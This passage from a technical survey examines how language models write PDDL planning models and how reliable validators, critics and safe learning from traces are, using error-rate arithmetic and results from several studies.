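The gap was much wider on tasks with durations or numerical quantities, where the pipeline accepted 73% and only 7% matched the reference. However, that comparison was stricter. The file had to reproduce the reference exactly, apart from object names, including the quantity to be minimised or maximised, so a file could describe the task correctly and still fail.

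Rosa and colleagues therefore also read 24 of the files themselves and compared each with its English description:

| | Critic accepted | Critic rejected |
|---|---|---|
| File faithful to the description | 9 | 8 |
| File not faithful | 3 | 4 |

The critic accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones, which is not much better than chance, though the sample is too small for precise rates. Wrong rejections did visible harm elsewhere in the study. In three domains without worked examples in the prompt, the share of drafts that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% after the repairs.

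A generated model may also lack a fact. If its vocabulary has no fridge-open, then take-milk cannot require it, open-fridge cannot make it true, and the user's wish for a shut door cannot be expressed. Soundness and completeness do not cover this error, because Aineto and Scala define them for models that share the same facts and actions. A guarantee of soundness therefore depends on somebody having already chosen an adequate vocabulary.

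### How much a verdict is worth

The *false-acceptance rate* α is the share of invalid plans that a validator accepts. The *false-rejection rate* β is the share of valid plans that it rejects. Someone who receives an accepted plan wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to be valid. That also depends on p, the share of proposed plans that are valid in the first place:

share of accepted plans that are valid = p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

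Suppose, purely for illustration, that α is 10% and β is 5%. If a language model proposes 1,000 plans and 40% are valid, the validator accepts 380 of the 400 valid plans and 60 of the 600 invalid ones. So 380 of the 440 accepted plans, or 86%, are valid. With the same two error rates but a weaker or stronger planner, the results are very different:

| Proposed plans that are valid | Accepted plans that are valid | Rejected plans that are valid |
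|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 86% | 4% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 51% |

With a weak planner, two out of three accepted plans are invalid, because the planner produces so many invalid plans that some pass the check. A strong planner's accepted plans are almost certainly valid, but about half of all rejections are mistakes, so sending rejected plans back for repair may do more harm than good. The strongest models in Cheng and Ling's sliding-puzzle experiment reached the goal every time, so any rejection of their plans would have been a mistake.

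A model's precision is the share of the plans it accepts that are valid. Aineto and Scala use precision to score learned models on single transitions, where a sound model has perfect precision. An unsound model's precision on one set of plans does not carry over to another set with a different share of valid plans.

### Retries

Rejected plans usually lead to another attempt. Take the 40% case again, and suppose that the language model gets up to five independent attempts and stops at the first accepted plan. On each attempt, the validator accepts a valid plan with probability 0.38, accepts an invalid plan with probability 0.06, and rejects the plan with probability 0.56. The chance of ending with an accepted invalid plan is then:

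0.06 × (1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + 0.56³ + 0.56⁴) ≈ 0.13

So the share of tasks that end in an accepted invalid plan rises from 6% to about 13%, and the share that end in an accepted valid plan rises from 38% to 82%. The other 5.5% of tasks end without an accepted plan. The increase in valid plans may well be worth the increase in invalid ones. Both shares rise because more tasks now end with an accepted plan, while the chance that an accepted plan is valid stays at 86%.

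A model's attempts at the same task are rarely independent. In the Blocksworld experiment by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4's success rate rose from 40% with one try to 72% with up to 25. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 92% after five. Some tasks were much harder for GPT-4 than others, and retries on the hard ones mostly produce more invalid plans.

In the extreme case, the language model always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest. If α is again 10% and errors are independent between attempts, the share of tasks solved after five attempts would still be about 40%, and 25% of tasks would end in an accepted invalid plan. On a task with no solution, the chance of an accepted plan after five attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

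The validator's errors are not independent either. If it rejects a bad plan once, it will reject that plan every time, so the result is better than these figures suggest if the language model keeps proposing the same plan. Feedback has the opposite effect, because the language model revises its plan until the validator accepts it, and the final plan may pass only because of a gap in the generated model.

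### When one language model writes both the plan and the model

The false-acceptance rate of a generated domain model depends on the planner whose plans it checks. Suppose the model is missing the requirement that the door be open before take-milk. The mistake does no harm if the planner always opens the door first, but if the planner often omits this step, the model accepts plans that it should reject.

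When the same language model writes both the plan and the domain model, the same mistake can appear in both. If the language model treats the milk as reachable through a shut fridge door, it will leave the action open-fridge out of the plan and the precondition fridge-open out of the domain model. The validator then wrongly accepts the plan. Two different language models can also make the same mistake, for example if both rely on a task description that does not mention the door.

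Suppose that 30% of the invalid plans come from a misconception that is also in the generated model, so the validator accepts all of them. Suppose also that it accepts the remaining invalid plans at the old rate of 10%. The overall false-acceptance rate is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%. In the 40% case, the share of accepted plans that are valid falls from 86% to 63%. The 30% is another made-up figure, but an α measured on invalid plans from another source will be too low if the planner and the model share misconceptions.

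The overlap is complete if a classical planner finds the plan in the generated model itself. Such a plan is valid in that model by construction, so checking it there again can only reveal a bug in the planner. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, measured how often plans of this kind fail. Their system has a language model write the domain and problem files, and a classical planner then looks for a plan. A further call to the language model translates the plan into the action names of a reference environment, which executes it. They tested several systems with DeepSeek v4 Flash on 106 tasks from four domains:

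| System | Plans found in the generated model | Plans that failed in the reference environment |
|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 104 | 9 (9%) |
| PDDLCoder without its plan critic | 101 | 28 (28%) |
| NL2Plan (an earlier system) | 67 | 19 (28%) |

When Laule and colleagues translated plans made with the true PDDL files, 98.1% worked, so most of these failures come from generated files that misdescribed the task rather than from translation.

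The plan critic in PDDLCoder is another call to the same language model. It receives the English description and the translated plan, but Laule and colleagues withhold the generated PDDL so that the critic judges whether the plan makes sense rather than how the PDDL is written. The critic had its largest effect in a new domain, where a robot moves coloured rings between pegs. The generated models often let the robot take a ring from underneath another. In this domain, 93% of tasks ended in a working plan with the critic, compared with 40% without it.

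The ring tasks also provide evidence that a language model does not always repeat its own mistakes. When Laule and colleagues asked DeepSeek v4 Flash to plan these tasks directly, with step-by-step reasoning and no PDDL, 97% of its plans worked. It evidently could follow the stacking rule while planning, even though it often failed to write the rule into a domain model. A domain model without the rule would therefore have had few bad plans to accept if it had been used to check those direct plans. The overlap between planning errors and domain-model errors must be measured in each domain, because it can't be inferred from the fact that the same language model wrote both the plans and the domain model.

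### What the 0% in LAPI(S)2 measures

In one set of results, plans were almost always valid in the model but apparently never valid in the world. In *LAPI(S)2*, a demonstration at the 2026 ICAPS planning conference, Musumeci, Drid and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write domain and problem files for 20 tasks in each of seven competition domains. They compared *self-consistency*, meaning success in the checks on the system's own output, with success in a simulator that used the true domain. Without feedback from the simulator, their system reached 96% self-consistency but 0% success in the simulator. They also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for plans directly, and found 100% self-consistency and 0% success in the simulator.

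Musumeci and colleagues attribute such failures to "semantic mismatches" and give no breakdown, but their results point to a cause besides wrong action rules. They also report 0% for LLM+P, an earlier system that had the true domain file and generated only the problem file. Since its action rules were correct, its plans must have failed because of errors in the problem file, such as wrong objects or initial facts, or because the simulator could not match the names in the plan with its own.

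Mismatched names are the more likely explanation for a result of exactly 0%. A wrong precondition affects only the plans that depend on it, whereas a simulator that uses the name `b1` will reject every plan about `block1` at the first step. Musumeci and colleagues use a language model to translate names into the simulator's vocabulary, but they describe this as part of the simulator step, so the plans from the other systems may not have been translated. NL2Plan also scored 0% in their comparison, but it solved 45% of the 106 tasks in Laule and colleagues' study, which included a translation step. The two studies used different domains and language models, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but they make it hard to interpret the 0% as a failure rate for action rules.

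Musumeci and colleagues used error messages from a simulator of the true domain to revise the generated files. All the resulting plans then passed the symbolic check (100% self-consistency), but only 73% executed successfully in the simulator. The execution rate ranged from 35% in a warehouse domain called Storage to 90% in Blocksworld and two other domains.

### Scoring a plan across several possible models

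Planning researchers dealt with doubtful domain models well before language models wrote them. In *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do), the person who writes the model marks where it may be wrong. Besides its definite preconditions and effects, an action can have *possible* ones, each with a weight between 0 and 1 (one half by default) for how likely it is to be real. A *completion* is an ordinary domain model that either includes or omits each possible precondition and effect, so K uncertain items give 2^K completions.

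The *robustness* of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it achieves the goal:

R(π) = sum of Pr(D) over all completions D in which π reaches the goal

The probability of a completion is the product of the weight of each item it includes and one minus the weight of each item it leaves out.

Suppose that the author of the kitchen model is unsure about two things. Take-milk probably needs fridge-open (weight 0.9), and go-to-fridge might add fridge-open because the door may open automatically (weight 0.2). For the plan "go-to-fridge, take-milk", the four completions are:

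| take-milk needs fridge-open | go-to-fridge adds fridge-open | Probability | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.18 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.72 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.08 | Yes |

The plan works in three of the four completions, but its robustness is only 0.28 because the remaining completion is by far the most likely. Adding open-fridge before take-milk raises the robustness to 1, since the longer plan works in all four. A validator with a single model would check the plan against only one completion and answer yes or no.

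Scores like this let users choose which kind of error to avoid. If the true model is one of the completions, accepting only plans with a robustness of 1 rules out false acceptances, and accepting every plan with a robustness above 0 rules out false rejections. A threshold in between allows both kinds of error.

These guarantees assume that a plan fails as soon as one action fails, as it does in VAL. Nguyen and colleagues use a more generous rule, in which a failed action leaves the state unchanged and the plan continues. They chose it so that a plan can include backup actions. In their example, with three uncertain items, a two-step plan reaches the goal in six of the eight completions, but under VAL's rule it would reach the goal in only four. Their robustness scores therefore measure whether a plan reaches the goal, even if some of its steps fail.

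Computing robustness exactly takes a lot of computation. Twenty uncertain items produce more than a million completions, and Nguyen and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models* therefore introduces lower and upper bounds on robustness that a planner can use to guide its search.

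The method also needs someone to mark the uncertain items, and a language model that omits a precondition by mistake will not usually mark it as possible. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) uses example plans to look for such omissions. If an expert's plan is optimal, every step in it must be necessary, so a kitchen model in which the plan still works without its open-fridge step must be missing something. The search adds candidate facts to the actions' preconditions or effects, starting with the fewest changes, and keeps the models in which the expert's plan makes sense.

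Another option is to have a language model write the domain model several times and count how many versions a plan works in. But Nguyen and colleagues assume that the uncertain items are independent of one another, and repeated drafts from one language model may not be. If the language model tends to omit the precondition that the fridge must be open, that precondition could be missing from every draft, and a plan that takes the milk without opening the fridge would get a perfect score.

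## Writing a domain model from text

A language model that turns a description into PDDL may have to write both a domain file and a problem file. A mistake in the domain file's action rules can affect every task in the domain, while one in the problem file affects only that task. Many published success rates are for problem files only, with a correct domain file supplied, so they are weak evidence of how well language models write action rules.

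### One action at a time

Several later systems build on a procedure that Lin Guan and colleagues developed in 2023 in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*. The language model writes one action at a time, from a prompt with five parts:

1. instructions, including the format of the answer
2. one or two worked examples from another domain, such as Blocksworld
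3. a description of the domain, including the robot's physical limits
4. a plain-English description of one action
5. a list of the predicates defined so far, which is empty at the start

A predicate is a fact with slots for objects. For example, `(robot-at ?r ?f)` is true if robot `?r` is at the piece of furniture `?f`.

The language model returns the action's parameters, its preconditions and effects in PDDL, and any new predicates, each with an explanation in English. The program adds the new predicates to the list and moves on to the next action. Without a shared list, the language model might write fridge-open in one action and door-ajar in another, so opening the fridge would not satisfy the precondition for taking the milk.

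After the last action, the program repeats the whole pass, this time starting with the full list. The kitchen robot shows why this helps. Suppose that the language model comes to take-milk before open-fridge:

| Pass | Action | Predicates already on the list | Preconditions it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take-milk | at-fridge | at-fridge, hand-empty |
| 1 | open-fridge | at-fridge, hand-empty, holding-milk | at-fridge, hand-empty |
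| 2 | take-milk | all of these and fridge-open | at-fridge, fridge-open, hand-empty |

On the first pass, nothing in the prompt suggests that a fridge can be open or shut. The language model defines the predicate fridge-open only when it writes the action open-fridge, and on the second pass it can use that predicate in take-milk.

VAL then checks the syntax and finds errors such as a predicate applied to the wrong type of object. The language model also translates each action into English so that a person, who need not know PDDL, can point out factual mistakes. In the experiment, one comment was that an item can no longer be picked up after the robot has mashed it. The program adds each comment or error message to the original conversation, and the language model rewrites the action.

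### Errors in the first drafts

Guan and colleagues tested this procedure in May 2023 on 41 actions from three domains. Graduate students who knew PDDL corrected the drafts, and each correction counted as one error:

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and facts in the corrected model | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5-Turbo errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 271 | 53 | 218 or more |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
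| Tyreworld (changing a wheel) | 13 | 108 | 4 | 94 or more |

Three of GPT-4's 59 errors were syntax errors. The other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. Some of the factual errors were harmless. For instance, a draft might require that an object can be picked up even though it already requires the robot to be holding that object.

GPT-4 fixed all 56 factual errors after 59 comments. The reviewer had to repeat one comment, and GPT-4 twice introduced a new error while fixing an old one. GPT-3.5-Turbo could not fix all of its errors. GPT-4's results are good evidence that it could follow corrections, but the experts had to find the errors first. Guan and colleagues used the corrected models, not the first drafts, in their later planning experiments.

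In the action for picking up an object from a piece of furniture, GPT-4 mistakenly left out the physical constraint that nothing be stacked on top of the object. It made this mistake even when the list already contained the predicates for stacked objects, so a second pass would not necessarily have helped. A validator using this draft would accept a plan that pulls a plate from the bottom of a pile. The models that Laule and colleagues generated in 2026 had much the same gap, which let a robot take a ring from underneath another.

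GPT-4 made about one error for every five items in the household domain, but only one for every 27 in Logistics and Tyreworld. The household domain's strict physical constraints probably made it harder. Logistics and Tyreworld are also public competition domains, so GPT-4 may have partly remembered their rules instead of working them out from the descriptions.

### What the description leaves out

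People describing an action usually say what it achieves but often leave out what it requires. "The robot takes the milk out of the fridge" makes it clear that the robot ends up holding the milk. The reader has to infer that the robot must first be at the fridge, with the door open and a hand free.

In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu compared three procedures for writing domain models from text, using nine language models and about 100 domains. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of written items that match a reference model with the share of reference items that the language model wrote. The best procedure for Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one action at a time and allowed three rounds of syntax correction. It produced files that followed PDDL's syntax rules 99% of the time, but its F1 score was 69 out of 100 for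 preconditions and 76 for effects. Some of the shortfall may be harmless, because a correct model can differ from the reference.

The comparison also supports Guan and colleagues' choice to write one action at a time. Before any correction, 65% of the domain files written this way parsed, compared with 32% of those written in one go. After up to three corrections, these figures rose to 93% and 87%.

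Language models fill in missing requirements from what they already know about similar actions, and they can do this from an action's name alone. In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote 24 new domains by hand to test language models on rules they could not have memorised. The models received descriptions of the types and predicates in each domain, along with the name and parameters of each action, either with or without a one-line summary. With GPT-5-mini, in one of the procedures tested, the F1 score for preconditions was 65.5 without the summaries and 66.0 with them. Tantakoun and colleagues attribute the small difference to the meaning already carried by names such as "light-fire" and "pick-up-package".

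A language model can guess an action's preconditions from its name when the action follows the usual pattern. Most people can open a fridge while holding something in the other hand, so the model might reasonably leave hand-empty out of the preconditions of open-fridge. This would be a mistake for the one-armed robot. The person writing the description therefore needs to mention whatever is unusual about the robot, but may not realise that it is unusual.

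A description may also omit vocabulary. In NL-pddlgym, a benchmark of 23 domains, Laule and colleagues list the action names but deliberately omit the predicates, so the language model must decide which facts the domain model needs. Because different sets of predicates can describe the same domain, the researchers test the resulting plans by executing them and do not claim that the generated files are equivalent to the originals.

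### Unfamiliar domains

On ALPSBench, nearly all the files from the stronger language models parsed, but few had the right meaning. Tantakoun and colleagues counted a generated domain model as equivalent to the reference if sample plans from each were valid in the other. GPT-5-mini did best, with four or five equivalent domain models out of 16, depending on the procedure. The only outside feedback came from a syntax checker, which can't check whether the rules are right.

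The eight hardest domains include effects that depend on the situation and rules about all objects of a kind. For each task in these domains, Tantakoun and colleagues compared one plan from the generated model with one from the reference model. In the most common disagreement, the reference model's plan was valid in the generated model, but the generated model's plan was invalid in the reference model. They call such generated models over-permissive and attribute the problem to missing preconditions. In a validator, being over-permissive is more dangerous than being too strict because it leads to accepting invalid plans.

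Missing items are also hard to notice in a review. In a second test, Tantakoun and colleagues gave the nine language models actions from eight of the domains, some with a deliberate mistake, and asked whether each action was correct. Without worked examples, the models flagged 29% of the correct actions as faulty and overlooked 12% of the faulty ones. When they had to name the faulty fact, they identified added facts 55% of the time and removed facts 45% of the time.

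Acting on such reviews can make a domain model worse. When Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu had Gemini 2.5 Pro review actions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the F1 score for preconditions fell from 66 to 55. The reviews often recommended removing necessary conditions. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may review better. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a language model can replace the human reviewer in Guan and colleagues' procedure.

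### Planner feedback in place of human comments

A newer system called LLM-DMGR replaces the human reviewer with several automatic checks. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, give it short descriptions of how each action changes the state, along with the names, parameters and types. It receives no list of predicates and no true domain model, and works in three stages:

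1. A language parser extracts relations such as (robot, at, room) from the text, and the system adds definitions from two lexical databases, WordNet and VerbNet.
2. The language model writes each action. A syntax checker and a second call to the language model look for mistakes, such as tile-clear and tile-free being two names for one fact. The language model has up to three attempts at each action.
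3. Classical planners try to solve one sample task in the assembled model. If none finds a plan, two language-model agents interpret the planners' output and debate what to change, and a third agent combines their suggestions. The system then rewrites the actions, for up to three rounds in total.

Liu and colleagues tested the finished models on ten new tasks in each of ten competition domains. They counted a task as solved if a planner found a plan in the generated model:

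| Method | DeepSeek-v4-flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt without feedback | 53% | 71% |
| One attempt with step-by-step reasoning | 86% | 84% |
| P&D-Tree, an earlier system that uses the true model for feedback | 88% | 79% |
| LLM-DMGR without stage 3 | 90% | 90% |
| LLM-DMGR | 95% | 93% |

Step-by-step reasoning accounts for much of the improvement over a single plain attempt, particularly with DeepSeek. LLM-DMGR's clearest advantage was in Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain with 109 preconditions and effects. It solved 47% of the Barman tasks with DeepSeek and 33% with GPT-5-mini, while the other methods compared, including P&D-Tree, solved none.

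This measure has a serious weakness for validation, however, because the plans did not have to work in the original domain. A kitchen model in which take-milk has no preconditions would count as a success on the milk task, with a one-step plan. Stage 3 uses the same criterion, since it stops as soon as one planner finds a plan. It can therefore detect a model that is too strict to solve the sample task, but not one that is too permissive.

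For more direct evidence, Liu and colleagues also compared the generated actions with the originals. They found that LLM-DMGR recovered 98% to 99% of the true preconditions and 97% of the true effects on average. This suggests that most of the models were not solving tasks simply by leaving out requirements, though the comparison does not count invented preconditions or effects.

It also shows that the two measures are only loosely connected. In the Movie domain, the generated models had only 85% of the true effects, yet the planner solved every task. In Barman, GPT-5-mini's models had more than 90% of the preconditions and effects, but the planner solved only a third of the tasks, apparently because about eight items were missing.

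LLM-DMGR's results are hard to compare with ALPSBench's. All ten of LLM-DMGR's domains come from public competition files, which the language models may have seen in training, and finding a plan is a much easier test than equivalence. The scores of 95% and 93% do not show that the system would write correct rules for a new warehouse or hospital.

Feedback can also include evidence from outside the generated model. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes a search through candidate models that uses sample problems, plans for them, and landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. A candidate model must contain a mistake if it rejects a plan known to work or allows one that skips a landmark. But somebody has to supply the plans and landmarks, which may be difficult in a domain nobody has modelled before.

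### Writing the initial state and the goal

When the domain file is already correct, the language model only has to describe one task in the vocabulary of that file. The best-known test of this is Planetarium, a benchmark of 145,918 task descriptions paired with correct problem files. The tasks come from Blocksworld, from Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, and from a domain in which robots paint floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, while others are more abstract, such as an instruction to turn every stack of blocks upside down, and the language model has to work out the individual facts.

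Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, checked GPT-4o's files in three ways:

| Check | Files that passed |
|---|---|
| The file parses | 96.1% |
| A planner can solve the task in the file | 94.4% |
| The file describes the same task as the reference | 24.8% |

GPT-4o did very well on the first two checks, but about seven in ten of its files described a solvable task that was not the right one or broke the conventions of the given domain. Many errors were breaches of convention. The Blocksworld and Gripper files in Planetarium do not use object types, but many published versions do, and the language models kept adding them. Zuo and colleagues found that accuracy rose considerably when they ignored these types. The best model they tested, a version of Gemma 2 27B they had trained on the benchmark, reached 34.2%.

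These figures are now out of date, although a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, still cites the range from 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents. In September 2026, Rosa and colleagues published results for newer models on samples of up to 60 Planetarium tasks. The ranges cover prompts with and without a worked example:

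| Language model | A planner can solve the task | Same task as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65–83% | 27–42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93–98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The strongest models on this benchmark now write almost as many correct files as solvable ones. Repairs helped little because 97% to 98% of Opus 4.7's first drafts were already correct. However, the benchmark covers three familiar domains with descriptions generated from templates, and the samples are small.

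For tasks with durations or numerical quantities, Rosa and colleagues had only their stricter comparison, which requires a file to match the reference in everything except object names. GPT-5.5 passed it in 7% to 13% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 22% to 25%, even though the pipeline accepted at least 93% of the files. Many of the mismatches may be harmless. On Planetarium without a worked example, only 77% of Opus 4.7's files passed the strict comparison, but all of its files were equivalent to the reference. The study shows only that accuracy on tasks with durations or quantities lies between the strict match rate and 100%.

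Language models also do well with less formal requests. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested how well six models translate goals that video game testers had written in everyday language. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording and from limits of the domain model. For example, if a game's domain model has no predicate for a locked door, no translation can express the goal of unlocking one.

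### Repairing problem files with a planner

Smaller models still make many mistakes in problem files, and a planner can help to find them. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, from June 2026, describes a system that receives a correct domain file and a description generated from a template. It passes each draft to a validator and a planner. If either fails, the language model receives the error report and makes a small edit, for up to five rounds. The test set had 1,000 tasks from 13 domains. The table shows how often the planner could solve the task in files that parsed:

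| Language model | Before training | After training on example files | After training, with planner feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

Training produced nearly all of the improvement in the first three models. It made GPT-OSS-20B worse, and the feedback only made up for that loss. With Llama, the plan from the repaired file also closely matched the reference plan in 81% of tasks, so most of the solvable files were probably close to the intended task.

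Every task in this test had a solution, because the researchers had discarded those that the planner could not solve. On an impossible task, the same feedback could lead the language model to write a less faithful problem file. If a user asks for the milk and a shut fridge, a faithful file has no solution. The planner reports a failure, and the easiest repair is to remove the requirement that the fridge be shut. The prompts used by Rosa and colleagues carry a similar risk, since they ask for a file that is both faithful to the description and solvable.

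### Programs that write the problem file

A short description can require a very large problem file. One sentence can describe 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in a single stack, but the PDDL would take tens of thousands of lines. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore have the language model write a Python program that generates the problem file. They give the model a correct domain file and descriptions of the domain and task. The model gets no feedback from a planner, but they prompt it a second time to check the repeating patterns in its code.

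They tested this approach on 270 tasks from four domains, with up to 100 blocks, floors, locations or children to serve, and required the generated file to match the reference. With programs, the strongest models remained accurate at every size and weaker models improved. The strongest models also did well on very large tasks without a program. With 300 children in a sandwich-serving domain, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 80% of the files correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 90%, but neither could complete a file for 1,000 children. On complex tasks, DeepSeek used up to nearly four times as many reasoning tokens to write the file directly as to write a program.

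A program can introduce a different kind of mistake. Jiang and colleagues examined errors in programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a weaker model, wrote without the second prompt. In the sandwich domain, all of these errors were in the loop that assigns children to tables. In one case, the correct program put child 1 and children numbered 22 and above at the third table, but Qwen's program divided the children into consecutive groups of equal size. One wrong line like this can put many children at the wrong table, but a person checking the program only has to read one rule instead of a separate fact for every child.

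## Learning a domain model from traces

A language model that writes a domain model from text has to guess whatever the text leaves out. A *trace*, which records the states and actions of a past execution, provides evidence about those gaps. If a robot took the milk, all the preconditions of take-milk must have held at that moment, including any the text omits.

### What successful actions show

Suppose that the kitchen robot's log contains two occasions on which it took the milk, one with the light on and one with it off:

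| | Before take-milk | After take-milk |
|---|---|---|
| Success 1 | at-fridge, fridge-open, hand-empty, not holding-milk, light-on | at-fridge, fridge-open, not hand-empty, holding-milk, light-on |
| Success 2 | at-fridge, fridge-open, hand-empty, not holding-milk, not light-on | at-fridge, fridge-open, not hand-empty, holding-milk, not light-on |

The table also lists what was false, because the algorithms described here allow negative preconditions. A fact or its negation is a *literal*, so the kitchen's five facts give ten literals. Juba and colleagues use three rules to interpret such records:

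1. A literal that did not hold before a successful action is not a precondition.
2. A literal that did not hold afterwards is not an effect.
3. A literal that held afterwards but not before must be an effect.

By rule 3, take-milk makes holding-milk true and hand-empty false. By rule 1, the state of the light doesn't matter, since the action succeeded with the light on and with it off. Four candidate preconditions remain: at-fridge, fridge-open, hand-empty and not holding-milk. Each may be a real requirement or may have held by coincidence, so 16 lists of preconditions fit both records. Further successes can eliminate candidates but cannot prove that any of them is required.

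One of the 16 lists is empty. Juba and colleagues point out that a model with correct effects and no preconditions is consistent with every successful trace but is clearly unsafe. A validator using it would let the robot take the milk through a shut door. Several well-known learning algorithms, including FAMA, guarantee only that their model is consistent with the traces, so they may return an unsafe one.

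The same problem affects newer systems that learn a model in the form of a program. *Tycho* (2026), a system for the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tests its program by replaying past interactions. According to its documentation, a route planned in the program is consistent with the program but may be wrong for moves the system has never observed.

### Safe action model learning

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, avoid unsafe models by always choosing the longest list of preconditions that fits. For an action a, with s the state before each success and s′ the state after it:

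- pre(a) = the intersection of all the states s
- eff(a) = the union of all the differences s′ \ s

The learned preconditions of an action are whatever held before every successful use, and its learned effects are all the observed changes. For take-milk, all four candidates become preconditions. The precondition "not holding-milk" is redundant, because a robot with an empty hand can't be holding the milk, but it does no harm.

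Stern and Juba prove that the resulting model is safe, or sound in the terms used earlier. The proof has two parts:

1. Every true precondition held in every success, so the learned list contains all of them. A state that satisfies the learned list therefore satisfies the true one.
2. Every learned effect is real, because somebody observed the change. The learner may have missed an effect, but only if the literal already held before every success. In that case it is also on the learned list of preconditions, so it already holds whenever the learned model allows the action, and making it true again changes nothing.

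For example, suppose a different kitchen has a motion sensor that turns on the light when the robot reaches the fridge. If the light was already on in every trace, the learner does not discover this effect. But it also makes light-on a precondition of go-to-fridge, so it never has to predict what that action does when the light is off.

Because the learned model is sound, a validator using it has a false-acceptance rate of zero, even if a language model wrote the plan and tends to make mistakes that no trace contains. This is a much stronger guarantee than any model written from text can offer, but it depends on four assumptions:

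- The traces record every state completely and correctly.
- An action always has the same result in the same state.
- Preconditions and effects are plain lists of literals, without alternatives or effects that depend on the situation.
- The vocabulary includes every fact that matters.

In *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024), Mordoch, Scala and colleagues prove that without the third assumption, learning a useful safe model may take exponentially many samples. Their example is a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type. A safe model must not allow the treatment until the traces show who will react, and the condition for a reaction could be any combination of facts about the patient. Their algorithm becomes practical if a person limits the number of literals in a condition and if no action can produce the same effect under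 two different conditions.

### How many traces are enough

A safe model learned from too few traces rejects almost everything, and an action that appears in no trace is never allowed. Stern and Juba therefore calculate how many traces are sufficient to make the model useful:

m ≥ (2 ln d × |A| / ε) × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of facts, and d is the number of values each fact can take (2 for true-or-false facts). With probability at least 1 − δ, a model learned from m traces will contain a plan for all but a share ε of new solvable tasks, provided those tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks in the traces. For the kitchen's four actions and five facts, with ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives 1,367 traces.

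The number of traces grows when the same kind of action applies to many objects, because the 2017 method learns separately about driving a truck from A to B and from B to C. Juba and colleagues' version learns one rule with parameters for the truck and the two places, so a single trip provides evidence about all trips. Its bound on the number of traces depends on the size of the parameterised model, not on how many trucks or places there are. For a small logistics domain with three actions, the bound is 324 traces at the same 5% settings.

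This version also assumes that the parameters of an action always refer to different objects. If an action with two parameters is observed only with the same object in both places, the trace doesn't show which parameter an effect belongs to. Juba and colleagues also describe an extended algorithm that handles such cases by allowing the action only where its effects are certain.

The bounds cover the worst case, and learning can be much faster. Juba and colleagues tested their algorithm on 12 competition domains and stopped when the learned model matched the true one. One trace was enough in 11 domains, and the other, a car-parking domain, needed two. In the largest floor-painting task, the algorithm needed 16 recorded steps and FAMA needed 52. The traces were clean and came from a planner, and the researchers could tell when to stop because they knew the true model. Someone without the true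 model cannot tell when the learned one matches it, though a safe learner's model is sound whenever they stop.

The bound is also less helpful for validation than for planning. It limits how often the learned model would reject a new trace from the same source, not how often it would reject a valid plan from a language model. Suppose the people who recorded the traces always turned on the light before sending the robot to the fridge. The learned model will require light-on and reject every valid plan that leaves the light off. The false-rejection rate could be 100% even though a planner using the learned model could solve every task by turning on the light first.

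Nor does the absence of a plan in the learned model prove that a task is impossible. If μ is the share of tasks that are solvable, Stern and Juba's analysis gives the probability that a task is solvable when the planner finds no plan:

εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ)

If 90% of tasks are solvable and the planner misses 5% of those, solvable tasks make up 31% of its failures. The planner rarely fails on a solvable task, but the share is this high because most tasks are solvable.

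### Learning from failures

Stern and Juba use only successful actions because they have in mind settings where a failed action is unacceptable, such as tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient. Recorded failures provide evidence that successes cannot, because if take-milk failed, at least one of its preconditions must have been false.

Aineto and Scala use both kinds of record in an algorithm called VSLAM. It is based on *version spaces*, a method from the early 1980s for keeping track of every hypothesis that fits the data. There may be far too many hypotheses to list, so the algorithm stores only the boundaries of the set. For preconditions, these are:

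- the *pessimistic* list P, the longest one that fits, which starts with every literal
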